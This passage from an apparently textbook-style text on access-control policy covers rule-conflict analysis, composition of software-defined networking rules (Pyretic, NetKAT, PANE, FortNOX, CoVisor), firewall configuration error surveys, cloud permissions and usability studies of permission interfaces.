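Monitors deal with conflicts as they happen, so a policy that can never produce a conflict doesn't need a monitor. Comparing the rules' subjects, targets and actions can reveal possible conflicts in advance, but it can also flag conflicts that never occur, because it ignores how the system behaves. Craven, Lobo and colleagues give an example from a hospital in *A Formal Framework for Policy Analysis*. One rule lets a patient's primary carer read the patient's record, and another forbids nurses in training from reading it. The rules seem to conflict when a trainee is a primary carer, but the hospital's system may prevent that.

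Craven and colleagues describe the system's behaviour in the event calculus, a logic for working out what is true at a given time from a list of the events that start or end each state of affairs. In the hospital, an assignment starts a nurse's role as primary carer, and enrolment starts the nurse's training. The analysis assumes a conflict, in which some nurse has both a permit and a deny for the same record, and works backwards, searching for a starting situation and a series of events that would lead to it. Logicians call this kind of reasoning abduction.

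Even if the system refuses to assign trainees, the search may find another route, in which a qualified nurse becomes a patient's primary carer and later enrols in further training. The analysis would return those two events in order, and the hospital could respond by ending a nurse's assignments at enrolment. *AppLP* (2017), a discussion of the uses of logic programming, counts such explanations as an advantage of the method. A list of overlapping rules doesn't help much with finding the repair.

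The event calculus can also handle rules that depend on timing. In one of Craven and colleagues' examples, Alice may delete a classified file if she notified its supplier ten minutes earlier and the supplier has not asked her to keep it. In their language, each obligation has a start time and a deadline, and the system records whether the subject fulfilled or violated it. Suppose a backup program must copy the merger files between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. every night, and a deny blocks access to them until 3 a.m. A check that ignored time would report a conflict, although the program could still copy the files between 3 a.m. and 5 a.m. If the deny lasted until 6 a.m., the program would violate its obligation every night.

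The same framework can check whether the rules cover every case and whether two policies are equivalent. But its answers depend on the description of the system. If hospital staff can also assign a carer by editing the database directly, and the description omits this, the analysis may miss a real conflict. The search can also take a lot of computation. *Reasoning about Policies using Logic Programs* studies the related problem of finding a history of events that would produce a given history of actions in a simplified PDL, and reports that the problem has high computational complexity.

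A policy without conflicts may still fail to do what the organisation wants. Sloman gives the example of a finance director who must keep the department's balance between £50,000 and £100,000. Policy agents of the time could not interpret that goal, so someone had to turn it into rules with definite triggers, such as freezing a personal account when it is overspent and allocating a fifth of any extra money to equipment. *AppLP* describes this step, called refinement, as one of the hardest questions in policy management. The two rules may never conflict, but the balance could still fall below £50,000 if the department's income drops.

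## Combining forwarding rules from separate network applications

When two rules call for different actions, a system can sometimes do both. For example, a network switch, which passes packets from one machine to another, can count a packet and also send it on. But a switch normally applies only one rule to each packet, so when two programs install rules in the same switch, one program's rules can stop the other's from working.

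The problem of combining forwarding rules arises in software-defined networking. In *Abstractions for Software-Defined Networks*, Casado, Foster and Guha (2014) trace this approach to two ideas: switches should all offer a standard set of packet-processing functions, and the software that controls the network should be separate from the switches. A central program, the controller, installs rules in the switches, often through the standard OpenFlow protocol. Each rule has a pattern, a priority and a list of actions, such as sending the packet out on a particular link, changing its destination address or dropping it. If several rules match a packet, the switch applies the one with the highest priority, much like a first-match firewall.

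### Two applications in one switch

Suppose the company runs its staff website on two identical servers, 10.2.0.21 and 10.2.0.22. Staff use a single address, 10.2.0.20, and a load balancer divides them between the servers according to their own addresses. A separate traffic monitor counts packets from contractors. Each application has its own rules:

| Rule | Priority | Source | Destination | Actions |
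|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (monitor) | 1 | Contractors (10.1.5.x) | Any | Count |
| M2 (monitor) | 0 | Any | Any | Drop |
| B1 (balancer) | 2 | 10.1.0.x to 10.1.127.x | Website (10.2.0.20) | Change destination to 10.2.0.21, send on link 1 |
| B2 (balancer) | 1 | Any | Website | Change destination to 10.2.0.22, send on link 2 |
| B3 (balancer) | 0 | Any | Any | Drop |

If a programmer puts both lists in one switch, M2 and B3 have to go last, but no position works for M1. If M1 is above B1, the switch counts a contractor's visit to the website and then drops the packet, because M1 has no forwarding action. If B1 is above M1, the contractor reaches the website but the switch doesn't count the visit. A firewall administrator could fix such a conflict by deciding which rule takes priority, but here the company wants both rules to take effect.

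Programmers used to solve this by writing one large program for all the tasks. In *Composing Software-Defined Networks*, Monsanto, Reich and colleagues criticise such programs as hard to write, test and reuse.

### Parallel composition

The Frenetic project, by researchers at Princeton and Cornell, developed software that merges the rules of separate programs. Pyretic, the project's Python platform, treats each module as a function that takes a packet and returns a set of packets. A module that drops a packet returns the empty set, and one that counts it returns a copy that goes to a counter instead of a link.

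Parallel composition, written f + g, gives both modules the same packet and pools what they return:

(f + g)(packet) = f(packet) ∪ g(packet)

To turn monitor + balancer into one rule table, take each monitor rule with each balancer rule. If some packets match both, write a rule for those packets with both sets of actions, and add the two priorities. The two monitor rules and three balancer rules give six combinations:

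| Made from | Priority | Source | Destination | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 and B1 | 3 | Contractors | Website | Count, change destination to 10.2.0.21, send on link 1 |
| M1 and B2 | 2 | Contractors | Website | Count, change destination to 10.2.0.22, send on link 2 |
| M2 and B1 | 2 | 10.1.0.x to 10.1.127.x | Website | Change destination to 10.2.0.21, send on link 1 |
| M1 and B3 | 1 | Contractors | Any | Count |
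| M2 and B2 | 1 | Any | Website | Change destination to 10.2.0.22, send on link 2 |
| M2 and B3 | 0 | Any | Any | Drop |

A contractor's visit to the website now matches the top rule, so the switch counts and delivers it. The M1 and B2 rule covers the same packets at a lower priority, so it never takes effect and a compiler can delete it, leaving five rules.

The method of adding priorities comes from Jin, Rexford and Walker's *Incremental Update for a Compositional SDN Hypervisor*. It can produce ties, such as the two rules with priority 2, but these are harmless. Any packet that matches both rules also matches M1 and B1, so the rule with priority 3 applies instead.

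Priority arithmetic reduces the work needed when an application changes its rules. In one of Jin, Rexford and Walker's examples, a router gains one rule and the combined table grows from six rules to eight. If the compiler numbers the rules from bottom to top, the insertion shifts other priorities, and the compiler has to install seven of the eight rules. If it instead sets each combined rule's priority by adding the priorities of the original rules, it installs only the two new ones. In their experiments, priority arithmetic reduced computation by a factor of four and rule updates by a factor of five, compared with recalculating the whole table.

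### Sequential composition

The load balancer can be built from two modules. A chooser changes each packet's destination from 10.2.0.20 to one of the two servers, and a router sends packets for 10.2.0.21 on link 1 and packets for 10.2.0.22 on link 2. Sequential composition, written f >> g, applies g to every packet that f returns, so the balancer is chooser >> router.

Compiling this by hand requires applying the chooser's change before comparing patterns, as the compiler does. The chooser's rules match packets for 10.2.0.20 and the router's do not, so comparing their patterns directly would find no overlap. Packets leave the chooser's first rule with the destination 10.2.0.21, which matches the router's first rule, and merging the two rules gives B1. Merging the other pair in the same way gives B2.

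The priorities are also combined differently, because the chooser's priority must outweigh the router's. Jin, Rexford and Walker multiply the chooser's priority by a number larger than any priority the router uses, then add the router's priority. If that number is 8, a chooser rule with priority 2 and a router rule with priority 1 combine into a rule with priority 2 × 8 + 1 = 17.

How modules are grouped affects the packets each one receives. In monitor + (chooser >> router), the monitor counts every packet from a contractor. In chooser >> (monitor + router), it counts only visits to the website, because the chooser drops everything else. If it counted by destination, it would also record the servers' real addresses instead of the public one.

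### Compatible and incompatible actions

CoVisor, a later system from Princeton, adds an override operator, which applies module A's rules to a packet and uses module B's only if A has no rule for it. The table compares the three operators on the same pairs of results.

| A's result | B's result | A + B | A >> B | A overrides B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Send on link 1 | Count and send on link 1 | Count only | Count only |
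| Drop | Send on link 1 | Send on link 1 | Drop | Drop |
| Send on link 1 | Send on link 2 | Send a copy on each link | Send on link 2 | Send on link 1 |
| No rule for the packet | Send on link 1 | Send on link 1 | Drop | Send on link 1 |

Forwarding rules have more kinds of action than permit and deny, and many of these can take effect together, whereas a permit and a deny for the same request never can. Parallel composition applies compatible actions together, as in the first row. Precedence matters only when actions conflict, such as when one module drops a packet that another sends.

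However, parallel composition does not identify those remaining cases. A drop adds nothing to the pooled result, so a firewall in parallel with a router blocks nothing. The firewall needs to come first in a sequence, as in `firewall >> (monitor + router)`, so that the packets it drops never reach the monitor or the router. If the company also wants to count the blocked packets, it can write `monitor + (firewall >> router)`.

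When two modules send the same packet to different places, the switch sends a copy to each without raising an error. This is right for a broadcast but wrong if the company meant the packet to have one destination. Somebody still has to notice the conflict and choose an operator that resolves it.

### Proving things about the combined program

NetKAT (Anderson, Foster and colleagues, 2014) is a network programming language whose programs obey a set of algebraic laws. It has operators for parallel composition (+), sequential composition (·) and repetition (\*). One law is p · (q + r) = p · q + p · r. A programmer can therefore replace chooser >> (monitor + router), where >> is sequential composition, with (chooser >> monitor) + (chooser >> router) without testing whether the two behave alike.

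Anderson and colleagues proved that the laws are sound and complete. Soundness means that any two programs the laws prove equal treat every packet the same way. Completeness means that the laws can prove the equality of any two programs that treat every packet the same way. The laws come from Kleene algebra with tests, a mathematical structure in which a test such as "the source is a contractor" is a program that passes some packets and drops the others.

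Many questions about a network turn into questions about whether two programs are equal, as Cornell PL's *NetKAT Language*, a set of course notes, explains. Let p stand for the rules in all the switches and t for the links between them. Then p · t moves a packet one hop, and (p · t)\* moves it any number of hops. The company can state that contractors never reach the merger file server like this:

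(source is a contractor) · (p · t)\* · (packet is at the file server) = drop

A proof of this equation covers every route through the network, including one that bypasses a firewall. Anderson and colleagues also use the laws to prove that one program's traffic cannot affect another's and that a compiler's output behaves like the original program.

The equation describes a fixed set of rules, but controllers change rules while packets are moving. Caltais, Tunç and colleagues (2021) extended NetKAT to cover these updates and gave laws for reasoning about safety while the rules change. C4DT's catalogue entry *NetKAT* lists KATch, a tool that verifies NetKAT programs automatically, and GKAT, a variant of the language restricted so that verification takes nearly linear time.

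### PANE's hierarchy

*Participatory Networking* (Ferguson, Guha and colleagues, 2013) describes PANE, which lets users and their programs ask the network to allow or deny certain traffic, reserve bandwidth, or route packets around a particular device. PANE organises these requests in a tree. Each node is a "share", which states who may make which requests about which traffic. Whoever holds a share can create sub-shares for other people.

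*Hierarchical Policies for Software Defined Networks* (Ferguson, Guha and colleagues, 2012) introduced the method for resolving disagreements. Each node has three operators, one each for conflicts between requests in the same share, between sibling shares, and between a parent and a child. In principle, every node can have its own operators, but PANE's prototype uses the same ones throughout. Deny overrides allow within a share and between siblings, and a child overrides its parent.

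Suppose the legal department's share denies contractors access to the merger file server, and the audit office's share allows access from the computer of Dana, a contractor. If the two shares are siblings, PANE blocks Dana. If the audit office's share is a child of the legal department's, PANE allows her access. A parent's deny is therefore only a default that a child can override. To prevent the override, the legal department has to create the audit office's share without the privilege of allowing traffic. No share below the audit office's can then have that privilege either.

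PANE can sometimes satisfy both siblings' requests. If one sibling reserves 10 Mbps for some traffic and another reserves 30, PANE reserves 30. If one allows the traffic and another reserves bandwidth for it, PANE makes the reservation, which also allows the traffic.

PANE also reports when a request will not take full effect, which ordinary deny-overrides does not do. For example, someone might ask to allow ports 1000 to 2000 when a sub-share has already denied port 1024. In strict mode, PANE rejects the request and gives the reason. In partial mode, it allows the other ports and reports that port 1024 is still denied.

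A compiler turns the tree into an ordinary rule table, and Ferguson and colleagues used the proof assistant Coq to prove that the table gives every packet the same action as the tree. Their original algorithm could produce tables that grew exponentially with the number of requests. Deleting rules that match no packets and rules fully covered by higher-priority ones reduces the growth to quadratic. With 40 requests, the worst case falls from some multiple of a trillion rules to some multiple of 1,600.

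On a test network, a flood of unwanted traffic cut a client's transfer speed from 24 Mbps to 5. When the client blocked the flood with its own firewall, the speed rose only to 8, because the traffic still used the shared connection. A deny request to PANE blocked the traffic inside the network and restored the full speed.

### FortNOX's roles

FortNOX settles conflicts by who wrote the rule. Porras, Shin and colleagues (2012), in *A Security Enforcement Kernel for OpenFlow Networks*, built it as an extension to a controller called NOX. It gives the highest rank to human administrators, then to security applications, then to all other applications. Applications sign their requests digitally so that they can't pose as someone of higher rank. When a new rule conflicts with an existing one, FortNOX does the following:

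- If the new rule's author has a higher rank, it deletes the old rule and installs the new one.
- If the new rule's author has a lower rank, it rejects the new rule and returns an error.
- If the ranks are equal, it follows the administrator's choice, which by default is to let the new rule win.

FortNOX also finds conflicts that a comparison of patterns would miss. Suppose an administrator has blocked contractors from the merger file server, and a faulty application tries to install a rule that changes the destination of contractors' packets from the website to the file server. The new rule's pattern matches only packets addressed to the website, so it doesn't appear to conflict with the ban. FortNOX lists every address a packet has before and after such changes, finds the file server in the list and rejects the rule.

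Porras and colleagues intend security applications to tighten the administrator's policy when a new threat appears, but ranking rules by author can prevent this. If an administrator has explicitly allowed all offices to reach the file server, and a security application then tries to block an infected laptop, the new rule conflicts with a higher-ranked one, so FortNOX rejects it under the procedure above. FortNOX also treats only forwarding and dropping as opposites, so it reports no conflict when two applications send the same packets to different places.

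Checking takes time, because FortNOX may have to compare each new rule with all the existing ones. Porras and colleagues tested it with up to 1,000 rules already in place and found that, at worst, the delay grew in proportion to the number of existing rules.

### CoVisor's independent controllers

Frenetic and Pyretic can combine only modules written for them. *CoVisor*, by Jin, Gossels and colleagues, describes a system that sits between the switches and several unmodified controllers, which may come from different suppliers and use different programming languages. The system intercepts the rules each controller sends and merges them according to a formula the administrator provides.

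In CoVisor, an administrator might write "large-transfer router overrides (ordinary router overrides drop)". CoVisor then applies the large-transfer router's rules to any traffic they match, applies the ordinary router's rules to the rest, and drops traffic that neither covers. This works like first-applicable, except that it orders whole applications instead of individual rules. The administrator can also limit what each controller may do, for example by forbidding a firewall from changing packets.

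CoVisor has to merge rules quickly because controllers change them constantly. In tests that combined 1,000 monitoring rules with 1,000 to 32,000 routing rules, its method was several orders of magnitude faster than recompiling everything. The number of updates sent to the switch did not grow as routing rules were added, because each monitoring rule overlapped with only one routing rule.

Combining a firewall with a router that followed it was harder, because about a fifth of the firewall's rules covered very wide ranges of addresses. Each of those rules overlapped with at least half of the router's 8,000 rules, so adding one could require thousands of new entries in the switch.

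The administrator also chooses what happens if a controller stops working. Jin and colleagues suggest that when a firewall's controller fails, CoVisor should replace the firewall's rules with one that drops every packet, which shuts off the traffic it was guarding. When a monitor's controller fails, they suggest leaving the monitor's rules in place so that traffic isn't interrupted.

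## How often people get access rules wrong, and why

A compiler that merges rules from several applications also merges any mistakes in them. To find out how common such mistakes are, some researchers have collected the rules of working firewalls and counted the errors. Others have asked volunteers to change file permissions and recorded how many got the intended result.

### Wool's firewall surveys

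Companies guard their firewall rules closely, so measurements are rare. *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) was the first to be published. Wool had access to customers' rule lists through helping to develop a firewall analysis program and co-founding the company that sold it. The survey covered 37 lists from 2000 and 2001, all for Check Point's FireWall-1. They came from research labs, universities, and businesses such as energy and media companies. The lists averaged 144 rules, and the longest had 2,671.

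Wool didn't know what each organisation wanted its firewall to do, so the survey counted violations of widely accepted practice, as an outside auditor might. It looked for 12 errors, including:

- letting any kind of traffic in from the Internet;
- letting Windows file-sharing traffic cross the firewall;
- letting administrators manage the firewall over an unencrypted connection;
- using a named set of addresses in which some are inside the firewall and others outside.

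Nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half of the firewalls. Almost 80% of the firewalls let in any kind of traffic and allowed insecure connections to the firewall itself. Only one firewall had just a single error, and Wool thought unsophisticated attackers or automatic worms could easily have got through all the others.

Wool repeated the survey with lists from 2003 to 2005. *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009) covers 84 lists, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco PIX firewalls, and checks them for 36 errors that can occur in either product.

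| Error | Share of firewalls |
|---|---|
| Outgoing email allowed from more than 256 addresses | Over 80% |
| Outgoing peer-to-peer file sharing allowed | Over 60% |
| A rule that permits any service to any destination | Over 60% |
| Incoming email, file transfers or address lookups allowed to more than 256 addresses | Over 45% |
| Incoming Windows file sharing allowed | 42% |

The survey uses the threshold of 256 addresses in place of knowledge about each company's network. A company needs to let email reach its mail servers, but hardly any company has hundreds of them, so a rule that lets email reach more than 256 addresses is almost always careless. Some of the findings may still not be mistakes, since Wool concedes that a small company might reasonably let all its computers send email directly. The survey also misses any mistake that breaks a company's own policy but no general guideline.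 For example, if the company in the merger example left contractors able to reach its file server, an outside auditor would see nothing wrong.

### What kinds of mistake they were

Most of these errors are permits that cover too much. Such a permit lets in the extra traffic under both first-match and deny-overrides, unless a deny also covers that traffic. The combining algorithm therefore can't be the main cause, though it plays a part in a few cases.

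For example, one of the 36 errors is letting in traffic on more than 2,000 ports. According to Wool, this usually happens when someone permits every port and puts denies for a few particular ports above that permit. Both products read their rules in order, so the denies work, but they stop only the traffic that the rule writer thought to block. Everything else is allowed, which is the reverse of fail-safe defaults.

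In other cases, the rule covers more than its author realised. If the writer of a Cisco rule leaves out the port number, the firewall applies the rule to all ports. Check Point's built-in "Any" object can cause a similar mistake. An administrator who wants to give office computers access to the Internet may permit them to reach "Any" destination. Most of the firewalls in the first survey had more than two network connections, typically with a separate segment for the company's public servers. "Any" includes that segment, so the rule also gives the office computers free access to those servers, and it often gives the servers free access to the internal network. As in the case of Dana, the contractor on the audit team, someone wrote a rule about a set without considering all its members.

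### Larger rule lists and newer software

Wool suspected that complicated rule lists contain more errors and devised a measure of complexity to test this. In the 2004 survey it was

complexity = rules + objects + i(i − 1)/2

where the objects are the named addresses and groups that the rules can refer to, and i is the number of network connections. A firewall with 144 rules, 968 objects and four connections has a complexity of 144 + 968 + 6 = 1,118, close to the survey's average of 1,121. Wool found that the number of errors was roughly the natural logarithm of the complexity plus 1.5, or 8.5 for this firewall. Every list with three errors or fewer had a complexity below 100. Being small was no guarantee, however, as two of the lists below 100 had six errors or more.

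That measure didn't suit Cisco's firewalls, so the later survey uses a new one. For Check Point, it multiplies the rules by the number of network connections and adds the objects. For Cisco, it is the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50, to allow for standard text. The fitted formula is

errors ≈ 8 log₁₀(complexity) − 10

which predicts about 6 errors at a complexity of 100, 14 at 1,000 and 22 at 10,000.

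Wool concludes that complex lists are too difficult for administrators to manage. But the survey counts each type of error once per firewall, however many rules contain it, so a longer list is more likely to have each error even if administrators take the same care with each rule. The correlation between complexity and errors therefore doesn't show that rules become harder to write correctly as the list grows, though that seems likely under first-match, where each rule's effect depends on the rules above it.

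Wool also recommends giving a new part of the network its own small firewall instead of adding more rules to the main one. The formula supports this less than it seems to, since one firewall with a complexity of 1,000 would have about 14 errors, while two with a complexity of 500 would have about 12 each, or 24 in total. The better argument for splitting is that someone who gets through one small firewall reaches only part of the network.

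Rule lists from newer software had fewer errors in the first survey but not in the second. In the first, the eight lists from older versions of FireWall-1 averaged 9.63 errors and the 29 from newer versions averaged 7.17. Between those versions, Check Point had changed its defaults so that new installations no longer permitted three kinds of traffic automatically, and a set-up wizard added two protective deny rules. These changes could have prevented five of the 12 errors. Wool thinks the actual gain was smaller because companies that upgraded an existing firewall kept their old rules.

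The second survey counted only errors in the rules people write, and the software version made no difference for either manufacturer. So better defaults prevented some mistakes, but nothing in the newer versions seems to have helped people write rules.

Cisco's firewalls had a median of 6 errors and Check Point's had 14, partly because the Cisco lists were less complex, with a median complexity of 315 against 1,117. At equal complexity the Cisco lists still had about five fewer errors, although the five largest were as bad as the worst Check Point lists. Five lists are too few to draw a firm conclusion from, and the two complexity measures may not be equivalent. Wool guesses that Cisco's product was harder to learn and use, which encouraged administrators to keep their lists short.

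Neither sample was random. The first came from organisations willing to pay for an audit, and the second from buyers of Wool's software, some of whom apparently already felt that their rules were out of control. The percentages may therefore be too high for firewalls in general, and they describe firewalls of more than 20 years ago.

*Provably Secure Networks* (2017) later analysed a single large firewall, the one protecting a computer networks group at the Technical University of Munich. In November 2013 it had about 2,983 rules, more than the longest list in Wool's first survey. For one service, remote login, the rules came down to 24 groups of addresses and 496 of a possible 576 permissions between them. The computed policy didn't exactly match the firewall's configuration. In general the firewall protected internal machines from outside access, but with many exceptions.

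A firewall's rules are often its only documentation, so the Munich analysis treats them as the security policy. When there is no other documentation, nobody can tell which exceptions are mistakes without asking whoever added them, and Wool's general guidelines wouldn't settle the question.

### Excess permissions in the cloud

Cloud platforms provide a different test, because they don't all use ordered lists. AWS, for example, uses deny-overrides.

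Researchers who study cloud permissions often look for excess privilege, which is access that people or programs hold but don't need. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (2022) uses data from several cloud platforms and explains how the excess builds up. Administrators put users into groups and attach policies to the groups to keep the number of policies manageable. This leaves some members with permissions they never use, which the paper calls dormant. An attacker who steals one of these members' logins gets the dormant permissions too. Separate policies for each user would be tighter, but they would be hard to keep up to date as people moved between teams.

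In the merger example, R3 lets the whole audit team read the merger files, even if only two auditors are working on the merger. No rule conflicts with R3 for the auditors who are employees, so changing the combining algorithm wouldn't remove their unneeded access.

Unused access can be necessary, as with an emergency account that nobody touches for years, and someone may use a permission every day that the company never meant to give. A count of unused permissions therefore measures how much an attacker could gain from a stolen login, and isn't an error rate comparable to Wool's.

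The 2022 paper also proposes a repair in which software writes a narrower policy and joins it to the existing one with a logical "and", so that both must allow a request. The researchers left the existing policies unchanged to avoid introducing errors. In AWS, the narrower policy would have to act as a cap, such as a permissions boundary, because ordinary allow statements only add permissions.

*CloudLens* (2024), a study of attacks on AWS accounts, blames misconfigurations on the complexity of the permission system, much as Wool blamed the complexity of firewall rules. In one of its examples, a ransomware attack uses a compromised user's permissions. Deny-overrides is unlikely to help in such a case, because an administrator who doesn't notice an excess permit has no reason to write a deny against it.

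### Access that people need and lack

Wool's surveys count only traffic that a firewall should have blocked, but rules can also refuse people access that they should have. *How users bypass access control* reports the experiences of 118 people in a multinational company. Their problems came mostly from the procedures for changing a policy, which could be slow, and from decisions by inexperienced people. Some staff bypassed the controls, for example by sharing passwords.

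The study relies on staff describing their own behaviour, so it doesn't measure exactly how often this happened, but it does show how a refusal can lead to excess access. If Dana is locked out of the merger files and borrows an employee's password, the file server applies the employee's rules, so R2 has no effect and the log records the wrong person.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University measured missing permissions more directly. Their system, Grey, let people open about 35 office doors with their phones. *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep* (Bauer, 2009) defines a misconfiguration in Grey as access that somebody intends to give but hasn't yet. A program looked for patterns in 10,911 recorded accesses by 25 people over 16 months. For instance, if most people who opened one door also opened another, someone who could open only the first was probably missing a permission. With suitable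 settings, about 70% of these predictions were right. In a simulation, fixing the omissions in advance cut the number of long waits at doors by 44%.

A related project, *A user study of policy creation in a flexible access-control system* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2008), avoided the outside auditor's difficulty by finding out what people wanted. It worked out the ideal policy for each person in a group of office users and compared it with the policy that person put in place. Under this definition, an error is any departure from what the person intended, whether the policy allows too much or too little. This definition is better, but applying it takes a lot of work for each person, so it is hard to use on hundreds of companies.

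### Showing people the result of their rules

The best-known experiments concern Windows file permissions. Maxion and Reeder studied the interface for setting them in 2005. Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009) write in *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* that this work showed people struggle to detect and resolve conflicts between rules. They also cite a US Senate investigation into improper access to the Judiciary Committee's computers as evidence that Windows permissions are easy to get wrong.

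*Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2008) attributes the errors to the interface. Windows XP showed a list of rules that people could view or edit only one at a time, so they had to work out for themselves how the rules interacted. The paper's alternative, the Expandable Grid, is a table with people and groups along one side and files and folders along the other. Each square shows the combined result of all the rules, green for allow and red for deny, and the user clicks a square to change it.

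The experiment compared the Grid with the Windows interface. Its 36 participants were engineering undergraduates with no experience of system administration, as Endert (2009), in *Visualization*, a set of course slides, records. They did nine types of task, each in a small and a large version. Bauer's slides give the share who succeeded:

| Task type | Grid, small | Windows, small | Grid, large | Windows, large |
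|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple conflict between rules | 67% | 61% | 72% | 61% |
| Complex conflict between rules | 89% | 0% | 100% | 6% |
| Simple change | 89% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Complex change | 61% | 0% | 67% | 17% |

The Windows users managed simple changes perfectly well. With complex conflicts, almost none of them succeeded and almost all of the Grid users did.

However, the Grid also used a different combining algorithm. The most recently added rule won, so clicking a red square always turned it green. (Endert's slides describe the change as allow beating deny, which is how it looks when the allow rule is newer.) Bauer, one of the researchers, acknowledges that the experiment couldn't show whether the display or the algorithm had made the difference, and the team ran another to find out.

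### Keeping the interface and changing the algorithm

The new experiment had 54 participants, all students in technical subjects who used computers daily but had never been system administrators. Each played a teaching assistant looking after the file server of a music department, with roughly 500 people and groups and 500 files and folders. The students worked in three groups of 18:

- the Grid with an algorithm based on specificity;
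- the Grid with the Windows algorithm;
- the ordinary Windows interface with the Windows algorithm.

Under the specificity algorithm, the most specific rule takes precedence, and deny overrides permit in a tie. Under the Windows algorithm, as Reeder and colleagues describe it, the rule set nearest the file takes precedence. If a permit and a deny are set on the same file, the deny takes precedence, even if the permit names the person.

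Training took about ten minutes. Participants learned how to check the final permissions and were warned that these might differ from any single rule, but the training didn't explain the algorithm. A participant succeeded only if they reached the intended permissions without making unnecessary changes.

Six of the tasks involved a conflict. In two of them, the specificity algorithm gave the right result once the participant made the requested group change, and in two others the Windows algorithm did. In the last two, both algorithms gave the wrong result, so the participant had to correct it.

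| Task | Algorithm that gives the right result unaided | Grid, specificity | Grid, Windows algorithm | Windows interface and algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning student: add to a group that may not read some files, but keep the student's own access to them | Specificity | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| Demoted assistant: move to the student group and end the assistant's own access to the grades | Windows | 50% | 88% | 78% |
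| Departing assistant: keep out of a folder, though the assistant's old group may read one file in it | Specificity | 94% | 39% | 0% |
| Instructor changing groups: keep access to a file through one group, despite a personal deny on its folder | Windows | 61% | 83% | 39% |
| Assistant's handout: allow editing, though one of the assistant's groups has a deny | Neither | 89% | 11% | 44% |
| Student's homework: allow reading, though one of the student's groups has a deny | Neither | 72% | 22% | 39% |
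| All six | | 70% | 42% | 33% |

Like Dana, the assistant with the handout belongs to one group with a permit and another with a deny. Many participants tried to help by adding a permit for the assistant by name. This works under the specificity algorithm, because a rule about one person is narrower than a rule about a group. Under the Windows algorithm, the group's deny still overrides the new permit. The participant has to either remove the deny, which may let in other members of that group, or take the assistant out of the denied group, which may change what else the assistant can do.

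The choice of algorithm made a difference of 78 percentage points on this task when both groups used the Grid. *More than skin deep* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2011), the published version of the study, reports a statistically significant difference between algorithms on five of the six tasks. Specificity did better on four of these, and the Windows algorithm did better on the fifth, the demoted-assistant task.

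### How far the result goes

Reeder and colleagues attribute 8.4 points of the overall improvement to the Grid and 28.7 to the algorithm. Those are averages, and the Grid's effect varied widely by task. When both interfaces used the Windows algorithm, the Grid raised success from 0% to 39% for the departing assistant and from 39% to 83% for the instructor. But on the last two tasks together, 6 out of 36 attempts succeeded with the Grid and 15 out of 36 with the ordinary interface.

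A likely reason is that the Grid encourages people to click a red square to change it, but with the Windows algorithm the square stays red if a group's deny is responsible. Showing the correct result evidently helps little if the obvious way to change it has no effect. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't test this difference. They also didn't test the ordinary Windows interface with the specificity algorithm, because building that combination wasn't feasible, so we can't say how much of the gain from specificity depends on the Grid.

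The outcome also depends on which tasks the researchers chose. They balanced the set so that each algorithm gave the right result unaided in two tasks, but four of the six tasks required giving someone access. Specificity helped mainly on those four, where 69% of attempts succeeded with the Grid and specificity, against 31% with the Grid and the Windows algorithm. On the two that required refusing access, the figures were 72% and 64%.

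The experiment didn't include the plain deny-overrides of XACML and AWS. That algorithm would have given the right result unaided for the demoted assistant and the departing assistant, and the wrong one for the other four tasks. Permit-overrides would have done the opposite, getting four of the six right. This is no reason to adopt permit-overrides, since deny-overrides would have scored higher on a set with more tasks that called for refusing access. Reeder and colleagues say they have no data on how often each kind of task arises in practice, and without it nobody can calculate which algorithm would cause the fewest errors in a real organisation.

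The type of error matters too. As Saltzer and Schroeder argued, a wrongful refusal tends to bring a complaint, but the demoted assistant may not report still having access to the grades. Half of the participants with the specificity algorithm failed on that task, because the assistant's personal permits overrode the deny on the student group. Reeder and colleagues call this a slight security risk. They argue that an interface like the Grid makes leftover permits easy to see, and that frustrated people may loosen a policy more than necessary if the system makes exceptions too hard. The second point fits what staff said about sharing passwords, but the first is less convincing because the participants who failed were using the Grid.

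The students also had a clear instruction for each task and finished it within minutes. Reeder and colleagues note that they couldn't recreate a situation where an administrator has to remember why a setting was made weeks or months earlier. Leftover permits would probably cause more trouble in that situation.

### Algorithm, interface and size

The surveys and the experiments are hard to combine because they varied different things. Wool's firewalls differed greatly in size and came from two manufacturers with different interfaces, but all used ordered lists. The 2009 experiment varied the algorithm and the interface, but every participant worked on the same file server. The 2008 experiment used policies of two sizes, but it changed the algorithm and the interface together. None of these studies shows whether the advantage of specificity grows or shrinks as a policy gets larger.

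The studies also looked at different mistakes. All six tasks in the 2009 experiment involved a conflict between rules, and the algorithm made a large difference. The firewall errors were mostly single permits that were too wide, which would be just as wrong under another algorithm. Wool's figures don't show what share of errors in working systems come from conflicts, so a company can't use the experiments to estimate how many of its own errors a different algorithm would prevent.

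The experiments also never tested first-applicable, although firewalls commonly use it. The participants were novices clicking on a screen, whereas people who write AWS or Cedar policies often write them as text, with conditions that can fail when a fact is missing. A developer who understands deny-overrides might avoid the mistakes that the students made with the Windows algorithm. But a developer looking at one AWS policy sees even less of the final result than a Windows XP user did, because the deny that matters may be in a policy that another team controls.

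## Finding out what a policy change will do

The effect of a policy edit depends on the rest of the policy, so an administrator can't judge it from the changed line alone. A new permit does nothing if a deny overrides it, and deleting one rule can bring a forgotten one into effect. Tongaonkar, Inamdar and Sekar describe the problem in firewalls, where administrators keep adding, deleting and moving rules. In *Firewall policy change-impact analysis*, Liu calls policy changes a major cause of firewall errors.

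Change-impact analysis compares two versions of a policy to find the effect of an edit. If P is the old version and P′ the new one, the analysis produces the set of requests q for which P(q) ≠ P′(q), with both decisions for each request.

*Change-Impact Analysis of Firewall Policies* (2007) applied the idea to firewalls. In the company's first-match list, F1 denies contractors the file server, F2 permits all offices to reach it, F3 denies it to an infected laptop, F4 permits all offices to reach any server on port 443, F5 permits the audit team to reach the file server on port 445, and F6 denies everything else. Here is the impact of four possible edits:

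| Edit | Packets to the file server whose decision changes | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Move F4 to the top | Contractors, port 443 | Deny to Permit |
| Move F3 to the top | Infected laptop, any port | Permit to Deny |
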